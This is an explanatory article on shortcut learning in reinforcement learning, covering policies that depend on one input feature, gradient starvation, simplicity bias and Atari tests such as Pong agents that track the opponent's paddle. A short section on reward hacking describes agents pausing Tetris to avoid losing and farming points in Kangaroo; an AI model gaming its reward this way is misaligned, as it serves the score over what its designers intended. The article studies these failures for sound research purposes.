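# Shortcut learning in reinforcement learning: policies that depend on one input feature

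## What it means for a policy to depend on one feature

In reinforcement learning, shortcut learning occurs when an agent learns to earn reward by a rule that works in training but may not work elsewhere. In a narrow form, the rule depends on a single feature of the agent's input. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes agents that score well at the video game Pong but do no better than random play when the opponent's paddle is invisible, even though they can still see the ball.

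### How reinforcement learning trains a policy

An agent is a program that acts in an environment. At each step, it receives an observation, picks an action, and gets a number called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The observation usually contains only part of the state. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it, so the same view of a door could occur in several places, each with a different correct action.

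An observation consists of input features, which are pieces of information such as a position, a sensor reading or a tag in a prompt. Some agents receive these features as a list of numbers. Others receive raw pixels, and the network has to extract features such as a ball's position from the image.

The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network with many adjustable parameters, written θ, and π<sub>θ</sub>(a | o) is the probability that it picks action a on observation o. Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to be quick.

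Policy-gradient methods adjust θ directly. The oldest of them, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, uses this update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Here G<sub>t</sub> is the return from step t onward and α is a small step size. The agent plays through an episode with its current policy. For every action it took, the gradient term (the part with ∇) gives the direction to change the parameters so that the action becomes more likely on that observation, and the size of the change grows with the return that followed. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that actions that led to high returns become more probable and actions that led to low returns become less so. This holds even when all returns are positive. Every action the agent tried then gets some upward push, but the probabilities must add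 up to one, so the actions with weaker pushes become less probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a later method that many of the experiments on shortcuts use, keeps this principle and limits how much one round of updates can change the policy.

The policy update uses the whole observation, the action and the return, but it has no term for which part of the observation produced the action. Suppose one Pong policy computes its move from the ball and another computes it from the opponent's paddle. If they make the same moves in every situation in training, their expected returns are equal, and the reward does not favor either policy.

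### Shortcuts

The term "shortcut" comes from work on neural networks in general. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. They reach this definition by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. Most rules do not even solve the training examples. Some solve those but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts solve both sets of examples but fail when the examples change systematically, while the solution the designer intended still works.

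In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a network learns to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorts new pictures with the same layout very well, but does no better than guessing when the shapes appear in the other corners, because it learned their locations. At least three rules would have worked on the original layout: sorting by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training data marks shape as the right one. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", though people looking at a star and a moon seldom disagree about it.

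The link between location and shape is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in training but is not part of the task. Moving the shapes is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Reinforcement learning researchers are badly placed to notice either, because they have usually tested an agent in the same environment that trained it. This is like testing the star-and-moon network only on pictures with the old layout. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that this habit hides the shortcuts.

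For an agent, a shortcut is a decision rule that earns reward in training by using a feature that may not stay predictive elsewhere. This definition is slightly broader than that of Geirhos and colleagues, who identify a shortcut by its failure on a changed test, because an agent can rely on a shortcut before anyone runs such a test.

### Single-feature reliance

A shortcut can draw on many features at once. Single-feature reliance is a narrower condition, and its definition makes no mention of what the designer wanted. Take an observation that the policy meets in practice, change the value of one feature, hold all the others fixed, and see whether the policy now picks a different action. Do the same for many observations and for each feature in turn. For feature i this gives a rate

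$$R_i = \Pr\left[\pi(o) \neq \pi(o^{(i)})\right]$$

where π(o) is the action the policy picks on observation o, and o<sup>(i)</sup> is the same observation with a different value in place of feature i. A policy relies on a single feature when one of these rates is high and all the others are low. There is no natural cut-off, so reliance comes in degrees.

The definition needs an intervention because watching the agent is not enough to tell which feature its policy depends on. If two features always vary together, the agent's actions will correlate with both, whichever one the network uses. Blüml and colleagues make the stronger claim that only altering the environment can show explicitly that an agent relies on a shortcut.

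A policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how hard such a dependence can be to detect. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records. The simulated patient is always in one of 716 conditions, each described to the policy by 47 features such as blood pressure, laboratory values and organ scores. The policy chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and it earns a reward of 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. The benchmark is small enough to calculate survival probabilities exactly, and they range from 0.633 under the worst possible policy to 0.8751 under the best.

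The trained policy reached 0.8751 and, judged by its reward, could not be improved. Gross then shuffled the values of one feature at a time across observations and recorded how the chosen treatments changed. In 93.4% of the states, the most influential feature was the amount of fluid given over the previous four hours. Removing that input from the network also lowered survival more than removing any other. Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose, based little on how well the patient's organs were working.

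The 93.4% figure is the share of states in which one feature ranked first, not the share of decisions that changed. The policy also did not learn from reward alone. Gross first trained the network to imitate an optimal policy, and during the reinforcement learning that followed, a safety mechanism replaced every suboptimal choice with an optimal one. The case therefore shows that a policy can score perfectly and still depend much more on one feature than on the others, but it does not show that reward produced the dependence. Gross did not test the policy on patients for whom the old dose was misleading.

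Because features often depend on each other, changing one alone can produce an observation that fits no possible state, such as a patient who has just received a large dose of fluid but whose running total of fluids is zero. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) argues that a policy's response to such an input cannot be interpreted. This objection is serious when the goal is to explain the policy's everyday decisions. It matters less when the goal is to study failure, since that involves testing what the policy does when features that used to vary together stop doing so. Even then, interventions that could happen in use are more informative. For example, an opponent in a game could stand still, but a patient's records would contradict each other only if they contained an error.

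### Three ways a feature can fail

In the simplest case, a policy has two actions, left and right, and copies a single feature whose value is "left" or "right". If the feature agrees with the correct action with probability p, the policy is correct with probability p, whatever the rest of the observation contains. In training p might be 0.99. After training, the feature can become uninformative, it can go missing, or somebody else can set it, and what happens to the policy depends on which of these occurs.

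When a feature becomes uninformative, it is still present and its values look normal, but they no longer predict the right action as they did in training. When p is 0.5, the copying policy does no better than chance, even if another feature determines the right action. Gross warns that the sepsis policy could fail this way, because the benchmark is built so that past doses are linked to the patient's condition, and in a real ward they might not be.

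In the extreme form of this failure, p drops below 0.5 because the old link has reversed, and the reversal may be hard to detect. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows the true side. Later, the agent starts on the left with probability only 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The camera still reads "left" 70% of the time, so someone who monitored only the readings would notice no change. But every reading is now false, and a policy that copied them would go from always correct to always wrong.

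A feature goes missing when a sensor breaks, a laboratory result is late or an object moves out of view. A neural network has a fixed slot for each input, so the missing value must be replaced, perhaps with a zero or the last known value, and the network processes the replacement as if it were a reading. If the replacement never changes, the copying policy repeats one action and succeeds only as often as that action is correct. The failure in Pong when the paddle is invisible is an example.

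The feature may be controlled by an opponent in a game or by a person who writes text that the agent will read. Random changes seldom give the feature its worst value every time, but an adversary can, and the success rate of a policy that copies the feature then drops to zero. The adversary does not need access to the agent's sensors. For example, if the agent's decisions depend on where another player stands, that player can change them by moving.

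A policy's performance under one of these failures is a poor guide to its performance under the others. Wibowo and colleagues split the agent's interaction with its environment into five parts that can change separately: the starting state, how states turn into observations, how the policy runs on its hardware, how the environment moves from state to state, and the reward. A dead sensor changes how states turn into observations. An opponent with new habits changes how the environment moves, while the observations stay accurate. In their experiments and in the published benchmarks they examined, no method performed best under every kind of change. None of the studies they selected for comparison had tested a change in the observations, which is what a missing reading affects. Their selection does not cover the whole field, but it is a reason to check which kinds of change a claim of "robustness"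 covers.

### Reward hacking and representation collapse

Single-feature reliance is easy to confuse with reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward. Geirhos and colleagues classify reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning, citing a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. Delfosse and colleagues describe a milder case in the game Kangaroo. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there and punch them.

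In Kangaroo, the points reward behavior the designer did not want, and an agent could pursue them while making full use of everything on the screen. Anyone who watches the agent during training can see this fault. In Pong, the points reward what the designer wants, and the agent earns them by playing well. Its fault is in the information it uses to choose its moves, which stays hidden until that information changes. Correcting the scoring would therefore help in Kangaroo but not in Pong. The two faults can occur together, but neither implies the other.

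Single-feature reliance is also called "feature collapse", which is easy to confuse with representation collapse. Representation collapse is a loss of dimensions in a network's hidden layer, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. A hidden layer that has shrunk to one number may still depend on every input, if that number is a weighted sum of all 47 of a patient's readings. A network can also compute hundreds of different hidden numbers from one temperature reading and ignore every other input.

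### When reliance is a fault

A policy that depends on one feature can be a good policy. A thermostat should depend on temperature, and it would work worse if it also responded to the time of day or the colour of the walls. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about object recognition, where a good rule ignores the object's position in the image.

Failure after a change does not prove that an agent was using a shortcut, because the change may have made the task harder. Any Pong player, for example, will miss the ball if it is hidden. Blüml and colleagues therefore changed Atari games in ways meant to make them easier, or at least no harder. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. They also had 128 people each play one game and its altered version, to check that the changes did not trouble humans. With all the changes taken together, every type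 of agent they tested lost a significant part of its score, and people adapted far better. Such losses are hard to attribute to difficulty. They suggest that the agents had learned something other than the task, but not that the agents depended on a single feature.

Relying on one feature becomes a fault when that feature can fail to indicate what the task requires. A thermostat relies on temperature, which is the quantity it controls, so its input is misleading only if the sensor is broken or badly placed. The previous dose of fluid is a less reliable guide to what a patient needs, because two patients who received the same amount over the past four hours can now require opposite treatment.

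## Why training settles on one feature

The policy update has no term for which part of the observation produced an action, so single-feature reliance must have other causes. It depends on how much reward the other features can add, and on which features gradient descent, which adjusts a network in many small steps, learns first. A small example illustrates both.

### Four cues and one point of reward

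In a hypothetical task, an agent chooses left or right, and each is correct half the time. It sees four cues that each point left or right. One strong cue is correct 90% of the time, and three weak cues are each correct 70% of the time. The cues' errors are independent. A correct choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong choice earns 0. The scores for this example, and all later calculations based on it, come from arithmetic, not from an experiment or a published source.

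A policy that copies the strong cue scores 0.90. To find the best policy, compare the odds. The strong cue favors its action by 9 to 1, and each weak cue favors its action by 7 to 3, or 2.3 to 1. The odds of independent cues multiply, so two weak cues reach 5.4 to 1 and three reach 12.7 to 1. The best policy therefore follows the strong cue unless all three weak cues disagree with it. It is correct if the strong cue is right and at least one weak cue agrees, or if the strong cue is wrong and all three weak cues are right:

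$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.3^3) + 0.1 \times 0.7^3 = 0.8757 + 0.0343 = 0.91$$

Learning three more features raises the score by only one point out of a hundred, because the two policies choose differently in just 5.9% of decisions, and the best policy is right in only 59% of those. Learning one or two of the weak features adds nothing, because two weak features never outweigh the strong one. The gap between the two policies' scores would reach twice its standard error only after about 7,000 decisions from each.

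The gap becomes much larger when the strong cue fails. If the cue is right only half the time, the policy that scored best in training scores 0.5 × 0.973 + 0.5 × 0.343 = 0.658. If the cue is always wrong, that policy is correct only when all three weak cues are right, so it scores 0.343. A policy that ignores the strong cue and follows the majority of the weak ones scores 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, however accurate the strong cue is.

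| Strong cue | Follow the strong cue | Best policy in training | Majority of weak cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.784 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.658 | 0.784 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0.343 | 0.784 |

Even a perfect learner would therefore end up with a fragile policy, since the best policy in training does worse than the weak cues alone once the strong cue fails. If the strong cue were right more than 92.7% of the time in training, the best policy would never overrule it. Relying on that feature alone would then be optimal, and no improvement in the learning algorithm could change that while the training data stayed the same.

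### How the learning signal shrinks

With two actions, a softmax policy computes a score z for the correct action relative to the other and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). Under REINFORCE, the agent earns the reward only when it picks the correct action, which happens with probability p. The gradient of log p then contributes a factor 1 − p. The expected update on one observation is the product:

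$$p(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta z$$

This factor is largest at p = 0.5 and goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. It is small near 1 because a policy that almost always takes the right action has little reward left to gain, and small near 0 because a policy that rarely takes the right action rarely gets a reward to learn from.

Suppose that z is a weighted sum of the four cues and that every weight starts at zero. Then p(1 − p) is initially 0.25 on every observation. The expected update to a cue's weight is this factor times the difference between how often the cue is right and how often it is wrong. This is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for the strong cue and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 for each weak cue, so the strong cue's weight grows twice as fast from the start.

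If a policy follows the strong cue 99% of the time and has learned nothing about the others, p is 0.99 when the strong cue is right and 0.01 when it is wrong, so p(1 − p) is 0.0099 either way. The update to a weak cue falls from 0.1 to 0.004, although the cue is as informative as before. Reward also pushes the policy toward this state. A policy that follows the strong cue with probability q, and otherwise does the opposite, scores 0.1 + 0.8q, so its score rises until q = 1.

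In supervised learning, every training example comes with its correct answer. The usual classification loss is cross-entropy, −log p, which makes the factor 1 − p instead of p(1 − p). Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, attribute the extra p in reinforcement learning to the agent generating its own training data. The two factors are nearly equal when the strong cue is right, but when it is wrong, the supervised factor is 0.99 and the reinforcement learning factor is 0.0099. The strong cue's errors are the best evidence that the policy needs other cues, but the reinforcement learner gets almost no signal from them. Averaged over all observations, the supervised update to a weak cue is 0.043, about eleven times the reinforcement learning update.

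Schaul and colleagues studied the effect of the extra p in a simple problem with two contexts and two actions, where the agent earns 1 for matching its action to the context. The contexts shared one parameter, so progress in one worked against progress in the other. When the policy started with low scores in both, it was more likely than not to begin in a region where one context improved while the other stalled or got worse. Learning then plateaued before performance in the second context caught up. The plateaus disappeared when the policy was trained with supervised learning, when the contexts shared no parameters, or when the agent chose actions at random. The study used contexts rather than input features, so the result supports the mechanism but does not show an agent neglecting a feature.

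In the four-cue example, following the expected updates numerically from zero weights shows three stages. At first, the three weak weights together exceed the strong one, and the policy's preferred action is the best one on every observation. The strong weight soon exceeds their sum, and the preferred action is then always the strong cue's. This second stage lasts more than twenty times as long as the first. It ends because the policy's action probabilities are still not close to 0 or 1 when all three weak cues oppose the strong one, so p(1 − p) stays large on those observations and the updates slowly correct the weights. In the third stage, the weak weights together exceed the strong one again. Stopping training during the second stage would give a policy that relied on one feature, even though the weak cues were as easy to read as the strong one.

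### A model of unbalanced training data

In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyze a similar delay. They train language-model agents to use notes from earlier tasks in later ones, and use a small model to explain why the mix of training tasks matters.

The model has two contexts. In the first, action 1 earns 0.6 and action 2 earns 0.4, and in the second the rewards are swapped. The policy sees the two numbers, z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub>, and computes the score of action 1 relative to action 2 as

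$$w_1 z_1 - w_2 z_2 + b_1 - b_2$$

The part with the weights w changes with the context, while the part with the biases b is the same in both contexts and so represents a preference for one action regardless of the input. The first context occurs with probability ρ.

If ρ is 0.5, the updates to the biases cancel. The weights grow together, and the policy learns to pick the better action in each context. If ρ is larger, more of the updates favor action 1, and the biases begin to grow at a rate proportional to 2ρ − 1. They have an advantage over the weights because the observations in the two contexts are similar. When both weights equal w, the context moves the score by only 0.2w in either direction, while a change in the biases moves it by the full amount of that change.

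At ρ = 0.8, always choosing action 1 earns 0.56 on average, and using the context earns 0.60. The agents in the simulation nevertheless preferred action 1 in both contexts throughout a run of 800,000 updates. Chen and colleagues prove that if the weights can grow without limit, the policy eventually learns the right action in both contexts. If large parameters are penalized, which is how they represent limited capacity, the preference for one action can be permanent. Policies trained with ρ at 0.7 or above, or at 0.3 or below, ended up strongly favoring one action in both contexts. The policy trained on balanced data earned the same reward in any mixture of the two contexts, 0.5693 after subtracting the penalty.

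A policy that always takes action 1 depends on no feature, so this is not single-feature reliance, but the training dynamics are similar. The biases act like a cue that is right 80% of the time and that the policy can follow without using its input. Once the policy follows that cue, the observations on which it fails contribute little gradient. In both examples the better policy gets more reward, but training can still take a very long time to reach it.

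### Gradient starvation

The strongest evidence that networks neglect useful features comes from supervised learning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) generalized the idea in *Gradient Starvation*. When a network learns one feature faster than the others, it soon classifies the examples containing that feature correctly. Those examples then contribute too little gradient for the network to learn their other features.

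In their simplest demonstration, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to sort points on a plane into two classes. The classes curved around each other, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, which left its boundary very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard methods for preventing overfitting did not restore the curve.

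The formal definition compares the strength of a feature in the training data with the network's response to another feature. Write s<sub>i</sub> for the strength of feature i, and z<sub>j</sub>* for how strongly the trained network responds to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that strengthening feature i in the data weakens the trained network's response to j. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength that are coupled in the training examples. The proof covers two-class problems with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights, and it treats the network as approximately linear in its parameters.

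Their experiment with colored digits resembles the four-cue example. A network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so a digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Its color predicted the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data and 80% in the other. The test reversed the link between color and label, and the network's accuracy fell to 23.7%. A network trained on gray digits reached 73.0%.

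Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, a method they call spectral decoupling. It keeps the network from becoming extremely confident based on one feature, and in their equations it removes the coupling between features. Accuracy on the reversed test rose to 68.4%. The network still used color but had also learned the shapes, so the training data already contained the necessary information. They had access to the test conditions when they chose the penalty's strength, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work if nobody knew which feature would fail.

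### Simplicity bias

A related account emphasizes how complicated a feature is. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure this by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify well with that feature alone. One cut is enough if positive examples have high values and negative ones low values, but the boundary needs four cuts if the classes alternate along the axis in five bands.

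In one set of experiments, one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly, but the networks used only the simple feature. Shuffling its values across examples reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features at once had no effect on accuracy, even when there were 249 of them. In a version with images, each picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck. The networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of the architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to learn from.

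Shah and colleagues also tested whether a network would rely on a simple feature when more accurate complex features were available. The simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was always right. Six networks of different sizes all scored about 95%, and, as before, shuffling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. The same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was removed, so they had enough capacity and data to learn the complex ones.

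Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to make the effect visible, and it is less clear how often the effect is this extreme in ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations relied on partly synthetic data because the field had no general definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues' experiments do show that it isn't safe to assume a network would have used the other features if they had been better.

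### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains the same kinds of networks by gradient descent, and a policy, like a classifier, receives little gradient from an observation it already gets right. This is good reason to expect policies to neglect other features in a similar way. The proofs do not transfer directly, because they assume fixed training data and losses other than the return.

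The differences mostly make the problem worse. The extra factor p weakens the signal on exactly the observations where the shortcut fails. An agent's behavior also determines which observations it sees next, which can make a feature look more reliable than it is. Cross-entropy penalizes confident errors heavily, which keeps a classifier from becoming certain from a cue that is right 90% of the time. Expected reward does not have this effect, so among policies that use only the strong cue, the one that always follows it scores highest.

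Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, they score the same and the policy gets no learning signal from that prompt. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, found this in 69% of 800 groups of four answers during one training run on school-level mathematics problems. They use "gradient starvation" to mean this lack of signal, not competition between features.

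The two meanings connect in the four-cue example. If the policy follows the strong cue 99% of the time, the four answers in a group will all be right or all be wrong with probability 0.99⁴ + 0.01⁴, or 96%. Almost every group would then give the policy no information about the weak cues. Larger groups reduce the problem. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, mathematical accuracy with the usual comparison to the group's average rose from 28.4% with groups of four to 81.7% with groups of eight. This result doesn't show whether larger groups also lead policies to use more features.

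### Representation collapse as a rival explanation

Perhaps policies rely on one feature because their hidden layers have lost the capacity to represent more. Representation collapse, the loss of dimensions in a hidden layer, does occur in reinforcement learning, and researchers measure it with an effective rank. They run the network on many observations and record the activity of the last hidden layer in a table Φ, with one row per observation and one column per hidden unit. The singular values σ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>2</sub>, … of this table, in decreasing order, give the amount of activity along each independent direction. One common version of the measure is the smallest number of directions that holds 99% of the total:

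$$\min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j^2} > 0.99\right\}$$

where D is the number of hidden units. A layer with hundreds of units can have an effective rank of only a few.

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured rank in a similar way, by counting the singular values above a threshold. They studied agents that learn to predict the return of each action and choose the action with the highest prediction. The rank of some agents fell close to zero in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. It stayed higher in Pong, where points come often. One agent on a version of Pong with fewer rewards began to improve only after its rank had recovered. Lyle and colleagues concluded that a sufficient rank appears necessary for progress but does not guarantee it. They proposed a penalty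 that keeps some of the network's features close to their initial values.

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) then found that ranks fell in PPO on most of the Atari games and simulated robots they tried. Reusing each batch of experience for more updates made the decline faster. In the worst runs, nearly all units in the last hidden layer stopped responding, performance collapsed, and the agent could not recover. PPO's limit on policy changes did not prevent this, because in a collapsed network an update meant for one state also changes the policy in others. Limiting how much the hidden layer could change between batches reduced the damage. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (2024) addressed another kind of collapse, in which learning to predict rewards drives a network's features toward zero. Its solution was to block the gradient of that prediction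 from reaching the features.

Moalla and colleagues observed that a fully collapsed policy gives the same action probabilities in every state, so it depends on no input, and it scores badly in training. A shortcut policy, by contrast, responds strongly to one input and scores well. Full collapse therefore cannot explain the Pong agents that play well until the opponent's paddle disappears.

A partial collapse might still leave a network with room for only one feature, but measuring the rank would not show this. In the four-cue example, the best policy and a policy that copies the strong cue can both have a rank of 1, since each needs only one hidden number. The studies by Lyle and Moalla measured how many dimensions the hidden layer used, not which inputs the decisions depended on, so they do not link collapse to reliance on one input. Establishing a link would require tracking both the rank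 and the policy's response to each input during training, and showing that the rank falls before the policy stops responding to its other inputs.

### Two causes that need different remedies

Apart from collapse, there are two possible explanations. Using the other features may barely increase the reward, or the optimizer may fail to learn them even though using them would increase it. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) separates similar causes for a different problem, why language models tend to settle on one of several correct answers. A reward for correctness is the same whether a model always gives one correct answer or varies among many, so the reward doesn't determine which policy training produces. The outcome depends on sampling, because the model samples its more likely correct answers more often during training and so reinforces them more. In a small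 simulation with three correct answers, the model ended up giving only the one that was slightly more likely at the start.

In the colored-digit example, the classifier relied on color mostly because it had little incentive to use shape as well. Color was a better guide than shape throughout training, so combining the two would not have improved accuracy, although it could have lowered the cross-entropy loss slightly by making the probabilities more accurate. The experiment by Shah and colleagues with the 95% feature shows a failure of optimization, because the networks did not use the complex features even though these would have raised accuracy by five percentage points.

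If the incentive is weak, the remedy is to use training situations where the strong cue fails more often. In the four-cue example, lowering the strong cue's accuracy from 90% to 80% raises the best score's advantage over the strong cue alone from 1 point to 4.7. If the optimizer is the cause, a larger incentive may not be enough, and the training method has to change, for instance by limiting the network's confidence, as spectral decoupling does.

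Removing the strong cue and training again can help show which cause is at work. In the example, a policy that then reached 0.784 would show that the network can learn the weak cues. If the policy trained on all four cues still scored 0.90, the main cause would probably be the weak incentive, because using the other cues could add only one percentage point. If the same test showed that the neglected features could add ten or twenty points, the incentive would be adequate and the optimizer would be the cause. Hiding the strong cue in some training episodes addresses both causes, since the agent can then earn reward in those episodes only by using the weak cues.

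## Pong: following the opponent's paddle

In Pong, the opponent's paddle is the strong cue. It follows the ball so closely that an agent can play well by watching the paddle, so learning to use the ball too would earn the agent little extra reward.

### How the paddle gives away the ball

Pong is a simple form of table tennis. The agent moves a green paddle up and down on the right of the screen, and the game's program moves a brown one on the left. A side scores when the other misses the ball, and the first to reach 21 points wins. The score of a game is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21.

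According to Blüml and colleagues, the opponent's brown paddle follows a fixed rule, moving down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. It moves this way even while the ball is flying toward the agent, when the opponent has no need to be near it. The height of the opponent's paddle therefore follows the height of the ball with a slight delay. To measure how closely, Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation was 0.996, and two rank correlations were 0.995 and 0.964.

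An agent that keeps its paddle level with the opponent's will usually be level with the ball too. Its paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it can be a few pixels off and still hit the ball. The opponent's paddle may also be easier to follow than the ball, because the ball can flicker on the screen. Delfosse and colleagues suggest this as a reason agents come to prefer the paddle, but they did not test it.

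### Hiding the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 20 million frames, giving the agents' networks the last four frames of the game in black and white. The agents scored 16.4 on average, compared with −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a human player. They played a recent version of the game, which is less predictable because it repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. On the older version that earlier studies used, the same method scored 20.9, which is nearly perfect.

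They then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, a variation they call NoEnemy. The agents failed to return the ball, so they did no better than random play. An agent trained with DQN, a method that learns to predict the future reward from each action, failed in the same way. The paper gives the scores on altered versions of Pong only in a bar chart, scaled so that random play is 0 and the human player is 100. The PPO agents' normal score of 16.4 is 105 on this scale.

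### Why saliency maps did not reveal the problem

Delfosse and colleagues describe a Pong agent that easily beat the visible opponent but could not return the ball when the opponent was hidden. They show saliency maps for this agent, which are pictures of which parts of the input most affect a network's output. Like the maps for other deep agents playing Pong, they highlight the ball and both paddles. Someone looking only at these maps would probably conclude that the agent plays sensibly, using the ball's position to return it and the opponent's position to aim past it.

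The maps may have been accurate. A bright patch on the opponent's paddle means the network's output changes when those pixels change, but it does not show what the network computes from them. The patch would be equally bright whether the network used the paddle to aim its shots or to estimate the ball's position. A bright patch on the ball is just as ambiguous, because the network might use those pixels for the ball's horizontal distance, to time its moves, and estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

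Delfosse and colleagues noticed the dependence in a different kind of agent that decides using readable rules. In one game situation, the rules behind its move used the vertical distance between the two paddles. This prompted the researchers to examine how the opponent moved, and then to test the ordinary deep agents without the opponent.

### Freezing the opponent

The NoEnemy test shows that the agents needed to see the opponent, but not why. Every training image contained two paddles, and a network may respond badly to an image with one paddle just because it was never trained on one.

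A second variation, LazyEnemy, avoids most of this problem. The code of the Atari games is not public, so Blüml and colleagues alter a game by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs. For LazyEnemy, they found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal velocity, which is positive when the ball is moving toward the agent. While this value is positive, they keep resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stands still until the agent hits the ball.

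Both paddles and the ball look as they did in training, but the opponent's paddle is no longer informative when the agent has to get into position. The ball is no harder to return than before, since the opponent cannot affect its flight after hitting it. An agent that copied the opponent's height would wait at the height where the opponent hit the ball, so it would return flat shots but miss most angled ones.

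Blüml and colleagues tested six deep reinforcement learning methods on LazyEnemy: PPO, DQN, three methods derived from DQN (MDQN, C51 and i-DQN), and IMPALA, which learns from many copies of the game running in parallel. All the agents had trained only on the normal game.

| Player | Normal Pong | LazyEnemy | Change relative to random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
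| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

The last column gives the change in score by the study's own measure, which subtracts the score of a random player (−20.6 in both versions). A change of −100% therefore means the agent has become no better than random.

Five of the six methods went from winning to losing heavily. PPO's score of −15 means it lost by about 21 points to 6. IMPALA's small drop in score is within the measurement uncertainty, so training on Pong doesn't always produce this dependence. However, IMPALA also played the normal game worse than every other method except C51. Blüml and colleagues think IMPALA's correction for old data, parallel data collection and smoother updates may explain its robustness, but they did not test these separately. The type of network may also matter,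 but the comparison can't show whether it does because the paper's descriptions conflict. According to the main text, IMPALA had a more complex network than all the other agents, but according to the appendix, PPO used an IMPALA-style network too.

LazyEnemy still gives the network new inputs, because in training the opponent never stood still while the ball moved away from it. Any test that separates the paddle's motion from the ball's has to use new inputs. The change would not affect a policy that used only the ball.

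### The same test on other games

LazyEnemy belongs to HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered versions of Atari games. Blüml and colleagues tested whether agents fail in the same way in other games, using one to four HackAtari variations for each of 17 games. Most of the variations simplify the game. The paper lists 32 variations, although it gives the total as 30 in one place.

They measured the effect of each variation by the change in score relative to random play:

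$$\frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

Here M is the agent's score, R is the random player's score, and "old" and "new" refer to the original game and the variation. R has to be measured in both because a variation can change how many points a player wins by luck.

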